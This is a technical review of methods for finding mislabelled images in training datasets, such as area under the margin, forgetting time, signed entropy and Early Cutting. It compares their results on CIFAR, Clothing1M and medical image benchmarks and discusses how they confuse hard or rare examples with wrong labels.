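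The method assumes that real label errors have margins no higher than planted ones, and pair-flip noise can break that assumption. The next table gives the margins for ten real classes when the network has memorised nothing and its probabilities match the label shares. The network then gives the extra class a probability of 1/11 for every image.

| Noise | Margin, correct label | Margin, wrong label | Margin, planted label |
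|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 2.08 | −3.58 | −2.08 |
| Pair-flip, 20% | 1.39 | −1.39 | −2.08 |
| Pair-flip, 40% | 0.41 | −0.41 | −1.79 |

Under symmetric noise, the real errors score well below the planted ones, so the cut-off catches them. At 40% pair-flip noise they score well above the planted ones, because the network has seen the same mistake so often that it partly learns to predict it. Consistent with this, Pleiss and colleagues found that the method still worked well at 20% pair-flip noise, where a cut-off near the top of the planted scores is high enough to catch most errors, but missed many more at 30% and 40%.

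The same weakness seems to appear on real data. On the full Clothing1M dataset, the method flagged 10.7% of the labels, although about 38% are thought to be wrong. Even if every flagged label was wrong, the method found fewer than a third of the errors, so the share it flags is a poor estimate of the noise rate. It flagged 16.7% on a sample of 100,000 images, and Pleiss and colleagues suspect that errors are harder to identify in larger datasets, which networks need more training to memorise. Confusion between similar garments could be another cause, since it resembles pair-flip noise.

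### Fitting groups to the scores

Another way to avoid checked labels is to treat the scores as a mixture of two groups. If a histogram of the losses has one hump near zero and another further up, a program can fit a bell curve to each. It starts with a guess, works out how likely each example is to belong to each group, uses those probabilities to re-estimate the groups' sizes, averages and spreads, and repeats until the values settle. An example belongs to the high-loss group with probability

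π₂g₂(s) / (π₁g₁(s) + π₂g₂(s)),

where s is its loss, π₁ and π₂ are the sizes of the groups as shares of the dataset, and g₁ and g₂ are the heights of the two bell curves at s. The usual cut-off is a probability of one half.

Suppose 80% of the examples form a group with an average loss of 0.5 and the other 20% a group with an average of 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The probability reaches one half at

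1.5 + (0.25/2) × ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.67.

This is slightly above the midpoint of 1.5, because an example of unknown origin is more likely to come from the larger group.

Fitting a mixture to the scores always produces a cut-off, even when the scores don't form two humps. When Pleiss and colleagues plotted AUM scores for real datasets, they did not find the two humps that artificial errors produce. In such cases, the mixture may separate easy examples from hard ones instead of right labels from wrong ones. On the original CIFAR-10 labels, nearly all of which are correct, a training method based on such a mixture discarded 15.5% of the images, compared with 3.0% for the planted class. At 30% and 40% pair-flip noise, mixtures missed about as many errors as the planted class did.

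Moturu and colleagues fit three groups instead of two, which leaves room for doubtful cases. They do not use the loss directly. Each example has a trust value α, which starts at 1, and the network trains towards a blend of the given label, with weight α, and its own prediction, with weight 1 − α. Training adjusts α along with the network. It lowers α when

−ln pᵧ > −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ,

that is, when the loss on the given label exceeds the entropy of the prediction, and otherwise tends to keep it high. For probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 the entropy is 0.85. The loss is 0.42 if the given label is the most likely class and 2.30 if it is the least likely, so trust falls only in the second case.

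After five epochs, the method fits three bell curves to the trust values and changes labels only in the lowest group. In preliminary experiments with two groups, it changed many correct labels in borderline cases. A middle group makes sense for medical images, where a network's prediction may differ from the label because the diagnosis is difficult. The trust values reached an AUC of 0.98 on the organ scans, but the researchers tested the method with symmetric noise, which makes the groups easiest to separate.

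### Finding the epoch at which to stop

No cut-off can rescue scores from a run that went on long after the network had memorised its wrong labels. Stopping at a planned drop in the learning rate is a rule of thumb, and stopping at the best validation accuracy means holding back data. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, look for the turning point in the training predictions themselves. Their method, Label Wave, counts how many predictions changed since the previous epoch:

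PCₜ = Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ,ₜ ≠ ŷᵢ,ₜ₋₁],

where ŷᵢ,ₜ is the class the network predicts for example i at epoch t. The count does not use the labels at all. It does require saving the predicted class, which a record of only the margin and the probability of the given label does not contain.

At first the count falls, because the network is learning shared patterns and its predictions become more stable. The count rises when the network begins to fit many of the wrong labels. Predictions for correctly labelled examples also change. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, more than half of the correctly labelled training images stopped getting eight correct predictions in a row after this point. Later the count falls again as the network memorises everything. Label Wave therefore uses the *first* low point, since the lowest count of the whole run may occur after the network has memorised the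 wrong labels.

To avoid stopping at a random dip, the method averages the count over the last few epochs and stops only if the average keeps rising. Suppose the averaged counts for 50,000 images are 9,000, 6,500, 5,000, 4,600, 4,800 and 5,300. If the method waits for two counts above the minimum, it stops after the sixth and goes back to the network that produced 4,600. Averaging over three epochs gave the strongest correlation with test accuracy, −0.96, compared with −0.86 for the raw count.

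Yuan and colleagues compared the network chosen with Label Wave with the best one of the whole run, judged by test accuracy. The difference was 0.45 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, 0.25 on the worst human labels and 0.44 on Clothing1M, and it stayed below one point across a wide range of networks and noise rates. Label Wave also did better than holding back training data for validation. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, test accuracy was 81.6% with Label Wave, compared with 80.3% when the researchers held back 5% of the training data and 77.4% when they held back 30%. Some of that advantage comes from training on more images.

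These experiments measured how well the chosen network classifies new images. They did not test whether stopping recording at the same epoch helps AUM or mean confidence find more errors. It is reasonable to guess that it does, since the turning point marks the start of memorisation. The basic experiments also kept the learning rate constant. A planned drop in the learning rate makes the weights change more slowly and would probably reduce the count by itself, which could hide the turning point or create a false one.

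Label Wave fails when the dataset has very few or no wrong labels, because the count may never rise. Yuan and colleagues point out that early stopping is hardly needed for accuracy in that case. Someone searching a nearly clean dataset for its last few errors still has to decide when to stop recording, and will have to use the learning-rate rule or a validation set instead.

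## Telling hard examples from mislabelled ones

A wrong label is one of several reasons a network may learn an example late. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) notes that the example may instead belong to a rare subgroup or follow a complex pattern that takes a more complicated rule or more examples to learn. Networks can also learn ambiguous images late.

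| Cause of late learning | Invented example | Is the label wrong? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A dog in plain view, labelled "cat" | Yes | Correcting or removing the label |
| Ambiguous image | A blur that could be a cat or a dog | Nobody can tell | A clearer picture |
| Rare subgroup | The only hairless cat in the dataset | No | More pictures of hairless cats |
| Complex pattern | Cats that differ from lynxes only in small details | No | More examples or longer training |

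Suppose a dataset of 50,000 images contains 1,000 mislabelled images and 4,000 correctly labelled but hard ones, and the network learns both groups equally late. Four out of five late-learned images then have correct labels, and no cut-off on learning time can lower that share.

### Scores that find every kind of difficulty

The usual scores respond to all of these causes. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, compared 13 scores on eight kinds of difficulty, in more than 14,000 experimental set-ups. They made some images in a dataset difficult in a known way, for instance by assigning a random wrong label, adding heavy pixel noise or shifting the object partly out of the frame. They then measured how well each score found those images. Mean confidence, the area under the margin (AUM) and similar scores did best overall.

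When used to look for wrong labels, a score that reliably finds objects shifted out of the frame also flags those correctly labelled images. The main experiments used one kind of difficulty at a time, so they measured whether a score separates difficult images from easy ones, not whether it separates two kinds of difficulty. Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that none of the scores can identify which kind a dataset contains. Random wrong labels were among the easiest problems to find, while atypical images and wrong labels that depended on the image were much harder.

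More recent work describes the same overlap. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) warns that a single threshold on EL2N, which measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the given label, can discard ambiguous but correctly labelled examples along with the mislabelled ones. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) plots AUM for CIFAR-100 with 10% of the labels wrong. Under ordinary training, the values for correct and wrong labels form two distinct but moderately overlapping groups.

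### The cost of discarding rare examples

Confusing the causes would matter little if late examples were useless anyway. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found that many of them are not. They measure how far a network memorises example i by comparing networks trained with and without it:

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i),

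where "correct" means predicting the given label. If 95% of networks predict the label of a hairless cat after training on that picture, but only 10% do without it, the value is 0.85. An ordinary cat has a value near zero, because other cats are enough to learn its label. The *influence* of example i on a test image is the same difference, measured on the test image.

Calculating this directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on random 70% samples of CIFAR-100, so about 2,800 networks trained on each image and about 1,200 did not. They did the same with 2,000 networks on ImageNet, where about 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

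They then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these test images depended on a single training image. When the researchers removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. This accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%.

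Part of this benefit is an artefact, because the pairs with the strongest influence, above 0.4, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and recognising a copy has little practical value. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar objects in unrelated photographs. The images with the highest memorisation values were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled examples. Feldman's theory explains why these are hard to separate. When a subgroup has only one member in the training set, the data may contain nothing that distinguishes that member from an error.

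Feldman and Zhang point out that preventing memorisation hurts accuracy most on under-represented groups, because the model has few other examples of them to learn from. Research on such groups therefore often gives difficult examples more weight, whereas a cleaning method would remove them. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second model. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes this method as assuming that the misclassified examples belong to minority groups.

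Suppose most photographs of cows show grass and a few show a beach. A first model that relies on grass misclassifies the cows on the beach. *Just Train Twice* gives those photographs more weight when training a second model, which then learns to rely on the animal. A cleaning method could discard the same photographs as probable labelling errors. But if most of the examples the first model misclassifies are mislabelled, *Just Train Twice* gives more weight to wrong labels. Anyone using either method needs to know why the model misclassified the examples.

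### Training on other data to see what the network forgets

Maini and colleagues get this information from a second round of training. They split the dataset into halves, A and B, and train a network on A until it fits every label. They then continue training the same network on B alone and check its predictions for A after each epoch. The *second-split forgetting time* of an example in A is the epoch from which the network no longer predicts the example's given label and never does so again. For example, if the network predicts the label after epochs 1, 2 and 4 of the second round, but not after epoch 3 or any epoch from 5 onwards, the forgetting time is 5.

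Training on the second half of the data, B, shows whether other examples support a label in the first half, A. Suppose A contains a dog labelled "cat". B contains many ordinary dogs with the correct label, and each pushes the network towards predicting "dog" for the mislabelled picture too. If A contains a hairless cat, B may contain nothing similar, so little pushes the network away from the label "cat". If A contains a cat that follows a complex but common pattern, training on other cats in B keeps the network from forgetting that pattern.

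Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier with far more dimensions than examples. After a certain amount of training on B, the classifier has forgotten the mislabelled example but not the rare one. With unlimited training it forgets both, though not the complex examples, so forgetting separates mislabelled examples from rare ones only for a limited time. The proof assumes that B contains no mislabelled or rare examples.

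The researchers tested rare and complex examples separately. To create rare subgroups, they merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups of five and gave the five original classes in each group 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Across 20 runs, average learning time depended strongly on subgroup size, but average forgetting time hardly did. To test complex examples, they mixed handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and mislabelled 10% of each. The network learned many correctly labelled photographs as late as mislabelled examples, but it forgot the mislabelled ones much sooner.

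The next table gives the AUCs of different scores for finding mislabelled examples when 10% of the labels are randomly wrong. Learning time here means the epoch from which the network always predicts the given label. Imagenette is a small, ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 |
| Number of forgetting events | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.781 |
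| Number of correct epochs | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Mean confidence | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

In Maini and colleagues' results, mean confidence is slightly better than forgetting time on CIFAR-10, and the number of correct epochs is better on CIFAR-100. These results contradict their claim that forgetting time beats the existing scores on every dataset. Combining learning and forgetting times gives the best result in all three columns, which suggests that the second round adds information missing from the first.

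Forgetting time was also more repeatable than learning time, with a correlation between runs of 0.81, compared with 0.52 for learning time. But forgetting time depends on the learning rate in the second round. If the rate is very low, the network can learn B without forgetting anything, and if it is very high, the network may forget everything at once. Scoring the whole dataset requires repeating the procedure with the halves swapped.

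A more serious problem appeared when the researchers trained a network to distinguish horses from aeroplanes. Among the first images it forgot were aeroplanes against green backgrounds and horses against blue ones. Their labels were correct, but most horses stand on grass and most aeroplanes are in the sky, so training on the second half pushed the network towards the wrong answer. Maini and colleagues use this pattern of forgetting to discover that a network relies on backgrounds. Someone cleaning data can therefore use the test to avoid discarding a rare example with unusual features, but not one that contradicts a common pattern, like the cow on the beach.

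### Comparing an image with and without its label

A network that has never trained on an image classifies it without the influence of its given label. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) compares an image's *prediction depth* in such a network with its depth when the image is in the training set. Prediction depth is the number of layers it takes for a network's prediction to settle.

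At each layer, the researchers find the 30 training images whose internal representations are most similar to a given image's and take the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this vote always agrees with the network's final prediction. If the votes at successive layers are "dog", "cat", "dog", "dog" and the final prediction is "dog", the prediction depth is the third of these layers.

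Prediction depth alone adds little information beyond learning time. In VGG16, a 16-layer image network, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 on four datasets. Depth is more useful when measured both with an image in the training set and with it held out. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on CIFAR-10, holding out a different random tenth of the images each time, so that about 25 networks trained without any given image. They averaged each image's depth separately over the networks that had trained on it and those that hadn't. The table lists the kinds of bird they found at each extreme.

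| | Settles early in training set | Settles late in training set |
|---|---|---|
| **Settles early when held out** | Easy: small garden birds | Looks like another class: birds flying in a blue sky |
| **Settles late when held out** | Ambiguous without its label: ostriches | Ambiguous: unclear photographs and rare kinds |

A clear picture of a dog labelled "cat" belongs in the top right. If the picture is held out of training, the network's prediction quickly settles on "dog". If the network has trained on it, the early layers still place it among dogs, and only the late layers produce the memorised answer "cat". For a picture of a rare animal, the prediction usually settles late whether or not the network has trained on it, because the picture has few close neighbours. The held-out prediction therefore helps to separate wrong labels from rare examples, which may have the same learning time.

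This fails on the flying birds. Their labels are correct, but without the label the network confidently classifies them as aeroplanes, so they end up in the same corner as mislabelled images. Rare and unclear images also share a corner, although rare images may warrant more training data and unclear ones may be worthless. The evidence for the four types is mainly sample images and average curves, so it does not show how many wrong labels the method would find.

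For the 100 images closest to the corner with the ostriches, the vote at the fourth layer was right 98% of the time, compared with 25% for the whole network. The early layers evidently contained the right answer, and later layers changed it. But these were the most extreme images in the dataset, so stopping at the fourth layer may not help elsewhere.

### Planting examples of each kind

Another approach is to create examples with known problems and see which of them a suspicious example resembles. *Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) adds small *probe sets* of 250 images each to the training data. Some sets contain typical or atypical images, chosen by how well other networks classify them without having trained on them. Others contain images with random labels, images with added pixel noise, or pure noise with a random label.

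During training, the researchers record the loss of every image at every epoch. For each ordinary image, they find the 20 probe images with the most similar loss curves, using the distance

√[Σₑ (ℓₑ − gₑ)²],

where ℓₑ is the image's loss at epoch e and gₑ is the probe's. If 14 of the 20 neighbours have random labels, five are atypical and one has added noise, the image gets a 70% chance of being mislabelled, 25% of being atypical and 5% of being corrupted. The method thus replaces a ranking from easy to hard with a choice between explanations. It also uses the whole shape of the curve, so two images with the same average loss can get different verdicts.

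Siddiqui and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with planted images that had not served as probes. The method identified the right category for 81.9% of images from the four most separable categories, which did not include randomly labelled images. When the researchers added that category and another of images unrelated to the dataset, accuracy fell to about 78%, and the two added categories were hard to tell apart. The method therefore distinguishes several kinds of difficulty well, but the 81.9% figure does not measure how well it recognises wrong labels.

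The images that it matched to the random-label probes show this difficulty. They included wrongly labelled digital watches, but also artistic pictures, barely visible objects, and scenes with several objects where more than one label would fit. Random labels may also be a poor model of human mistakes. An image of a wolf that an annotator labels as a dog could easily have a loss curve closer to those of the atypical images than to those of the randomly labelled ones.

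Probes can also represent minority groups. On two image datasets where the class usually correlates with an irrelevant feature, the method found minority examples at least as well as *Just Train Twice*, without repeated training runs to find the best stopping point. However, the probes in this test were the entire validation set, with known groups, rather than 250 automatically generated images per category. Someone who doesn't know that a subgroup exists cannot build a probe for it, and adding more probes won't separate two categories that have the same loss curves.

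### Giving the network more views of doubtful images

More data should help a network learn a rare example but not a mislabelled one. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) use this difference to separate the two, by training the network on extra versions of difficult images. They randomly crop and mirror all the images for the first three epochs. From the fourth epoch, they do this only to the 20% of images whose given labels the network assigns the lowest probability. Different crops of a hairless cat may help the network learn what hairless cats look like, but different crops of a dog labelled "cat" still conflict with the correctly labelled dogs.

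In the test datasets, made from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 20% of examples had shuffled labels, 20% were atypical and 60% were typical. Without crops or mirroring, the probabilities of the atypical and mislabelled images increasingly overlapped until they were impossible to separate by the end of training. Altering every image helped, but the network began to memorise the wrong labels late in training. When the researchers altered only the doubtful images, the atypical ones rose in the ranking while the mislabelled ones stayed near the bottom throughout.

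This is encouraging because it changes the outcome of training instead of only measuring it. However, D'souza and colleagues compare distributions of ranks, which do not give the share of wrong labels that a cut-off would find. In one version of their experiment, "atypical" images appeared once in the training set and typical images twice, which is a mild form of rarity. In the other, the atypical images were those that were hardest for other networks to classify when held out. This choice is more convincing, but some of those images could already have been mislabelled.

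The intervention also had mixed effects on the network's test accuracy. Compared with altering every image, altering only the doubtful ones raised accuracy from 77.0% to 85.4% on the harder version of CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 60.4% to 56.4% on the equivalent version of CIFAR-100. Cropping a blurred picture does not make it clearer, so the method helps little with ambiguous images.

### Giving entropy a sign

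Some methods need neither a second round of training nor planted categories, because they take more information from the original history. Li and colleagues, who showed that a hard photograph of a mole and a mislabelled one can have nearly identical entropy curves, add the missing comparison with the label. Their *signed entropy* at epoch t is

sₜ = +Hₜ if the network predicts the given label

sₜ = −Hₜ if it predicts another class,

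where Hₜ is the ordinary entropy of the predicted probabilities. The *signed entropy integral* (SEI) is the sum over all epochs:

SEI = Σₜ sₜ.

A low value suggests that the example may be mislabelled. The next table shows this value for the four invented training histories used earlier to compare scores. All four images are labelled "cat".

| Image | Entropy, summed over six epochs | SEI |
|---|---|---|
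| Easy cat | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Hard cat | 3.51 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary dog | 2.93 | −1.71 |
| Cat-like dog | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Entropy alone makes the hard cat look more suspicious than the ordinary dog. The sign corrects this, because the network predicts "cat" for the hard cat at four of the six epochs, but for the dog only at the last one. But the sign also makes the cat-like dog look more trustworthy than the easy cat, because the network always predicts the dog's wrong label, with somewhat uncertain predictions.

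The formula also gives more weight to an uncertain prediction against the label than to a confident one, although the confident one seems better evidence of an error. At epoch 2 the network gives the ordinary dog a probability of only 0.10 of being a cat, which adds −0.33 to the score. At epoch 5 the probability is 0.40, which adds −0.67, twice as much. AUM gives more weight to the confident prediction, with margins of −2.20 at epoch 2 and −0.41 at epoch 5.

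Even so, SEI did well on three collections of medical images: skin lesions, retinas and prostate tissue. Li and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some images, mostly with classes that a trained network tended to confuse with the true one. Like Pleiss and colleagues, they set the cut-off by planting examples in an extra class, but they used the average of the planted examples' scores instead of a high percentile. The table gives F1 scores with 20% of the labels wrong. The F1 score is a kind of average (the harmonic mean) of the share of flagged labels that are wrong and the share of wrong labels found.

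| Score | Skin lesions | Retinas | Prostate tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy without a sign | 45.1% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Signed entropy at the last epoch | 44.6% | 44.3% | 56.3% |
| AUM | 57.2% | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| SEI | 59.4% | 52.7% | 78.2% |

Both the sign and the sum over epochs clearly help, but some of SEI's lead over AUM may come from the type of network. Li and colleagues used CLIP, which compares images with written descriptions of the classes. With an ordinary 50-layer image network, SEI scored 57.6% on skin lesions, almost the same as AUM, but it scored 75.6% on prostate tissue and kept most of its lead there.

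The method also worked on naturally occurring errors. For a set of chest X-rays, the researchers compared labels taken from written reports with the majority view of five radiologists. SEI reached 83.6% and AUM 80.3%. On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, SEI reached 81.4% and AUM 74.5%.

SEI still flags many hard examples as suspect. With half of the prostate labels wrong, it flagged between 13.7% and 25.9% of the correct labels, depending on the class. The rate was lowest for benign tissue, the smallest class. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the method does not discard minority patterns. But benign tissue made up about a sixth of the images, so the result is little evidence of how SEI treats a rare subgroup within a class. The method also assumes that each image has one correct label, and Li and colleagues leave images on which experts disagree for future work.

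### Following the trend

A hard example and a mislabelled one may have the same average probability for their given labels, but with different trends during training. Pan, Wei and colleagues use this difference in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025). Using the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, they looked at images labelled "dog" that had a high average loss over the first 30 epochs. For real dogs, the probability of "dog" was still low but rose faster than that of any other class, whereas for cats labelled "dog", the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster than that of "dog".

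The method, Confidence Tracking, follows the gap between the given label y and every other class c:

d_c(t) = p_y(t) − p_c(t).

If all the gaps tend to grow, the label is probably correct. To decide whether a gap is growing, the researchers use the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of epochs:

S = (number of pairs in which the later gap is larger) − (number in which it is smaller).

Only the direction of each change counts, so one extreme value has little effect. The test then applies a small correction to S, divides it by the spread expected by chance, and accepts the label only if the result exceeds a threshold for every competing class.

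With two classes, the gap grows whenever the probability of the given label grows. Over the first four epochs, the hard cat's probabilities are 0.40, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.65. The later value is larger in five of the six pairs and smaller in one, so S is 4. The ordinary dog's probabilities are 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, which gives two increases, two decreases and two ties, so S is 0. After six epochs, S is 13 for the cat and 9 for the dog, out of a possible 15. The dog's gap now has an upward trend too, because the network has begun to memorise its label, so the trend is informative only early in training. Four epochs are too few for a reliable test, and Pan and colleagues began selecting examples after 30.

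They use the trend to recover correct labels that another method has rejected. The table shows the results of combining it with a mixture of two bell curves fitted to the losses, and with AUM, on CIFAR-100 with about 40% of the labels wrong. Each artificial error changes an image's label to the next class in a group of five similar classes. The table gives the number of correct and wrong labels each method keeps per 1,000 correct labels in the dataset, calculated from the published percentages.

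| Method | Artificial errors: correct kept | Artificial errors: wrong kept | Human errors: correct kept | Human errors: wrong kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of losses | 638 | 9 | 728 | 85 |
| Mixture and trend | 821 | 30 | 846 | 126 |
| AUM | 720 | 115 | 847 | 156 |
| AUM and trend | 767 | 97 | 857 | 156 |

When the errors were artificial, adding the trend to the mixture of losses kept 183 more correct labels, but also 21 more wrong ones. With human errors, it kept 118 more correct labels and 41 more wrong ones, so about a quarter of the additional labels were wrong. Adding the trend to AUM helped much less, especially with human errors, probably because AUM already compares the label with the highest-scoring alternative.

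Pan and colleagues attribute the rising trend to the influence of the majority of examples, which also makes networks learn correct labels first. Like learning order, the test is therefore unreliable when most similar examples have the same wrong label. If annotators label most dark, blurred cats as "dog", the test will classify those labels as correct.

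## When wrong labels are learned early

A reviewer checking the list of suspects can confirm the label of a correctly labelled example that the network learned late, but won't see a mislabelled example that it learned early. Cleaning without a reviewer makes this worse, because many programs train a new network on the examples learned earliest, including those with wrong labels.

### Which errors do the most damage

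Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, compared the harm done by wrong labels that a network learns early and late. They added 40% instance-dependent noise to CIFAR-10, trained a network, and recorded when it first predicted each image's given label for two epochs in a row. They sorted the 20,000 mislabelled images by this learning time into five groups of 4,000, and trained a new network on each group combined with the 30,000 correctly labelled images.

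In every combination, about 12% of the labels were wrong (4,000 of 34,000), so only the choice of errors differed. The network trained with the earliest-learned errors had clearly lower test accuracy than those trained with later groups. The same happened on CIFAR-100.

The researchers also estimated how much individual training images raised or lowered the loss on clean validation images, with positive scores meaning harm. The first 4,000 mislabelled images that the network learned had an average score of 4.96, and the last 4,000 averaged 3.01. The first 4,000 correctly labelled images averaged −2.22. By this estimate, mislabelled images learned late are still harmful, but only about 60% as harmful as those learned early.

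When Yuan and colleagues first trained a network on the 30,000 clean images and then added the errors, it still learned the earliest group much faster than the later ones. So these wrong labels were not easy only because the first network was still early in its training.

Their explanation is that the images resemble the classes they were wrongly given. In one example, an airplane over a wide stretch of sea has the label "ship". In another, a CIFAR-100 picture with a mostly orange background has the label "orange". To measure the resemblance, they took each image's internal representation in the layer before the output and calculated

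r = distance to the centre of the wrong class / distance to the centre of the true class.

An r below 1 means the image lies nearer the wrong class. The researchers measured r after ten epochs in a run with 20% instance-dependent noise. Of the mislabelled images whose wrong labels the network had already learned, 53.8% had an r below 1, compared with 5.4% of the other mislabelled images. The median r was 0.83 for the first group and 3.92 for the second.

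This evidence is partly circular. The network computes its prediction from that same layer, so an image it classifies as a ship will usually lie near other ships. The experiment with the network trained on clean data is more convincing.

The resemblance could also explain why wrong labels learned early do more damage. An airplane labelled "ship" can strengthen the network's link between sea and ships, which affects many other pictures, whereas memorising a label late affects few others. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge having no formal theory of why the early errors are worse.

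### Early Cutting

Their remedy, Early Cutting, uses a later state of the network to recheck what it learned early. This is unusual, because later states are normally the less trustworthy ones. The procedure is:

1. Train on the noisy data and keep the examples with the earliest learning times. To keep 60% of the data after three rounds, the method keeps about 84% in each, since 0.843³ ≈ 0.60.
2. Among these, take the two thirds that the network learned first.
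3. Load the network from the epoch at which it began to overfit. For each of these candidates, compute the loss on the given label, the highest probability the network gives to any class (its confidence), and the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
4. Remove a candidate if its loss is in the top 10%, its confidence in the top 20% and its gradient in the bottom 20%.
5. Repeat with the remaining data, and after the third round train a new network from scratch.

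The next table applies the first two tests to three invented images labelled "ship".

| Image labelled "ship" | Probability of "ship" | Probability of "airplane" | Loss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship in plain view | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Ship in fog | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Airplane over the sea | 0.02 | 0.97 | 3.91 | 0.97 |

Only the airplane has both high loss and high confidence, because the network confidently predicts a different class. Some hard examples also get confident wrong predictions, so the third test uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If this gradient is small, slight changes to the pixels would hardly alter the loss, so the mismatch between the prediction and the label is stable.

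An example fails all three tests only if the network learned its label early and later stopped predicting it. Early Cutting therefore finds wrong labels that the network stops predicting before memorisation begins. It can't find the cat-like dog from the invented histories, because the network predicted "cat" for it at every epoch.

### What the extra step gains and costs

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, comparing selection by learning time alone with the same selection plus Early Cutting. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

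| Noise | Test accuracy, learning time alone | Test accuracy with Early Cutting | Wrong labels removed | Correct labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 89.4% | 89.7% | 55 | 43 |
| Between similar classes | 84.3% | 84.9% | 182 | 9 |
| Pair-flip | 84.7% | 85.9% | 74 | 87 |
| Instance-dependent | 83.1% | 84.3% | 274 | 26 |

The method removed at most 87 correctly labelled images, and losing them should do little harm because early-learned images tend to have many others like them in the dataset. But it left most of the errors in place. Under instance-dependent noise, the share of wrong labels in the selected data fell only from 12.5% to 12.1%, so more than 3,000 wrong labels remained.

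Removing more errors did not always improve accuracy more. Under pair-flip noise, the method removed more correct labels than wrong ones and accuracy rose by 1.2 points, while removing 182 errors between similar classes added only 0.6 points. In the researchers' other CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy with Early Cutting had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3 points between runs, so the gain under symmetric noise could be due to chance.

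Early Cutting's lead was bigger in larger comparisons. On CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise, it reached 69.9%, compared with 61.7% for *Late Stopping*, the earlier method it builds on. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.4% and 86.1%. The full system also used two networks that learned from each other's predictions and running averages to steady the training, so the cutting step may account for only part of the lead.

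The loss test matters most. When the researchers left it out, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.4%, below the 83.1% they got without any cutting. Leaving out either of the other two tests lowered accuracy by about half a point.

Yuan and colleagues chose the percentiles on a validation set and then used the same values everywhere. Multiplying or dividing them by up to four changed accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the cutting step had raised accuracy by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 with that kind of noise, so a drop of less than one point could cancel the benefit. The method also needs an estimate of the noise rate to decide how much data to keep.

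The tests took about 70 seconds in total on CIFAR-10, where a single epoch took 43 seconds. Most of the time goes to the repeated training, which brought the full procedure on CIFAR-100 to about 15 hours. Using one round instead of three reduced this to nine hours and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

Yuan and colleagues warn that with severe noise or very unequal class sizes, the method could remove correctly labelled examples of rare classes. A reviewer can avoid this by using the three tests to produce a second list of suspect examples instead of deleting anything. In the experiment above, 91% of the images removed under instance-dependent noise had wrong labels, as did 46% under pair-flip noise. Only 10% to 13% of early-learned images picked at random would have had wrong labels.

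### A class with mostly wrong labels

A later network can reject a wrong label only if it has learned what the true class looks like. In the Clothing1M class where Pickler and colleagues found most scores no better than chance, 149 labels are right and 1,185 are wrong. The class contains about an eighth of all the wrong labels in the part of the dataset they tested, so the failure noticeably affects the overall results.

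No cut-off can make a random ranking useful, but a reviewer can recheck this class without a ranking. Because 89% of its labels are wrong, rechecking all 1,334 images will correct an error on almost nine checks out of ten. The difficulty is noticing the class, since a noise rate for the whole dataset would hide the problem. A reviewer can find it by checking 20 random labels from each of the 14 classes. This takes 280 checks, and about 18 of the 20 labels from this class would be wrong.

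Small classes can fail in this way even when the overall noise rate is modest. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tests Co-teaching, in which two networks pick low-loss examples for each other, on skin-lesion images with 20% instance-dependent label noise. Correctly labelled images had clearly lower losses than mislabelled ones in the largest class, but in two small classes they had higher losses than most of the mislabelled ones. Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image of those two classes early in training, and the final accuracy on both was zero.

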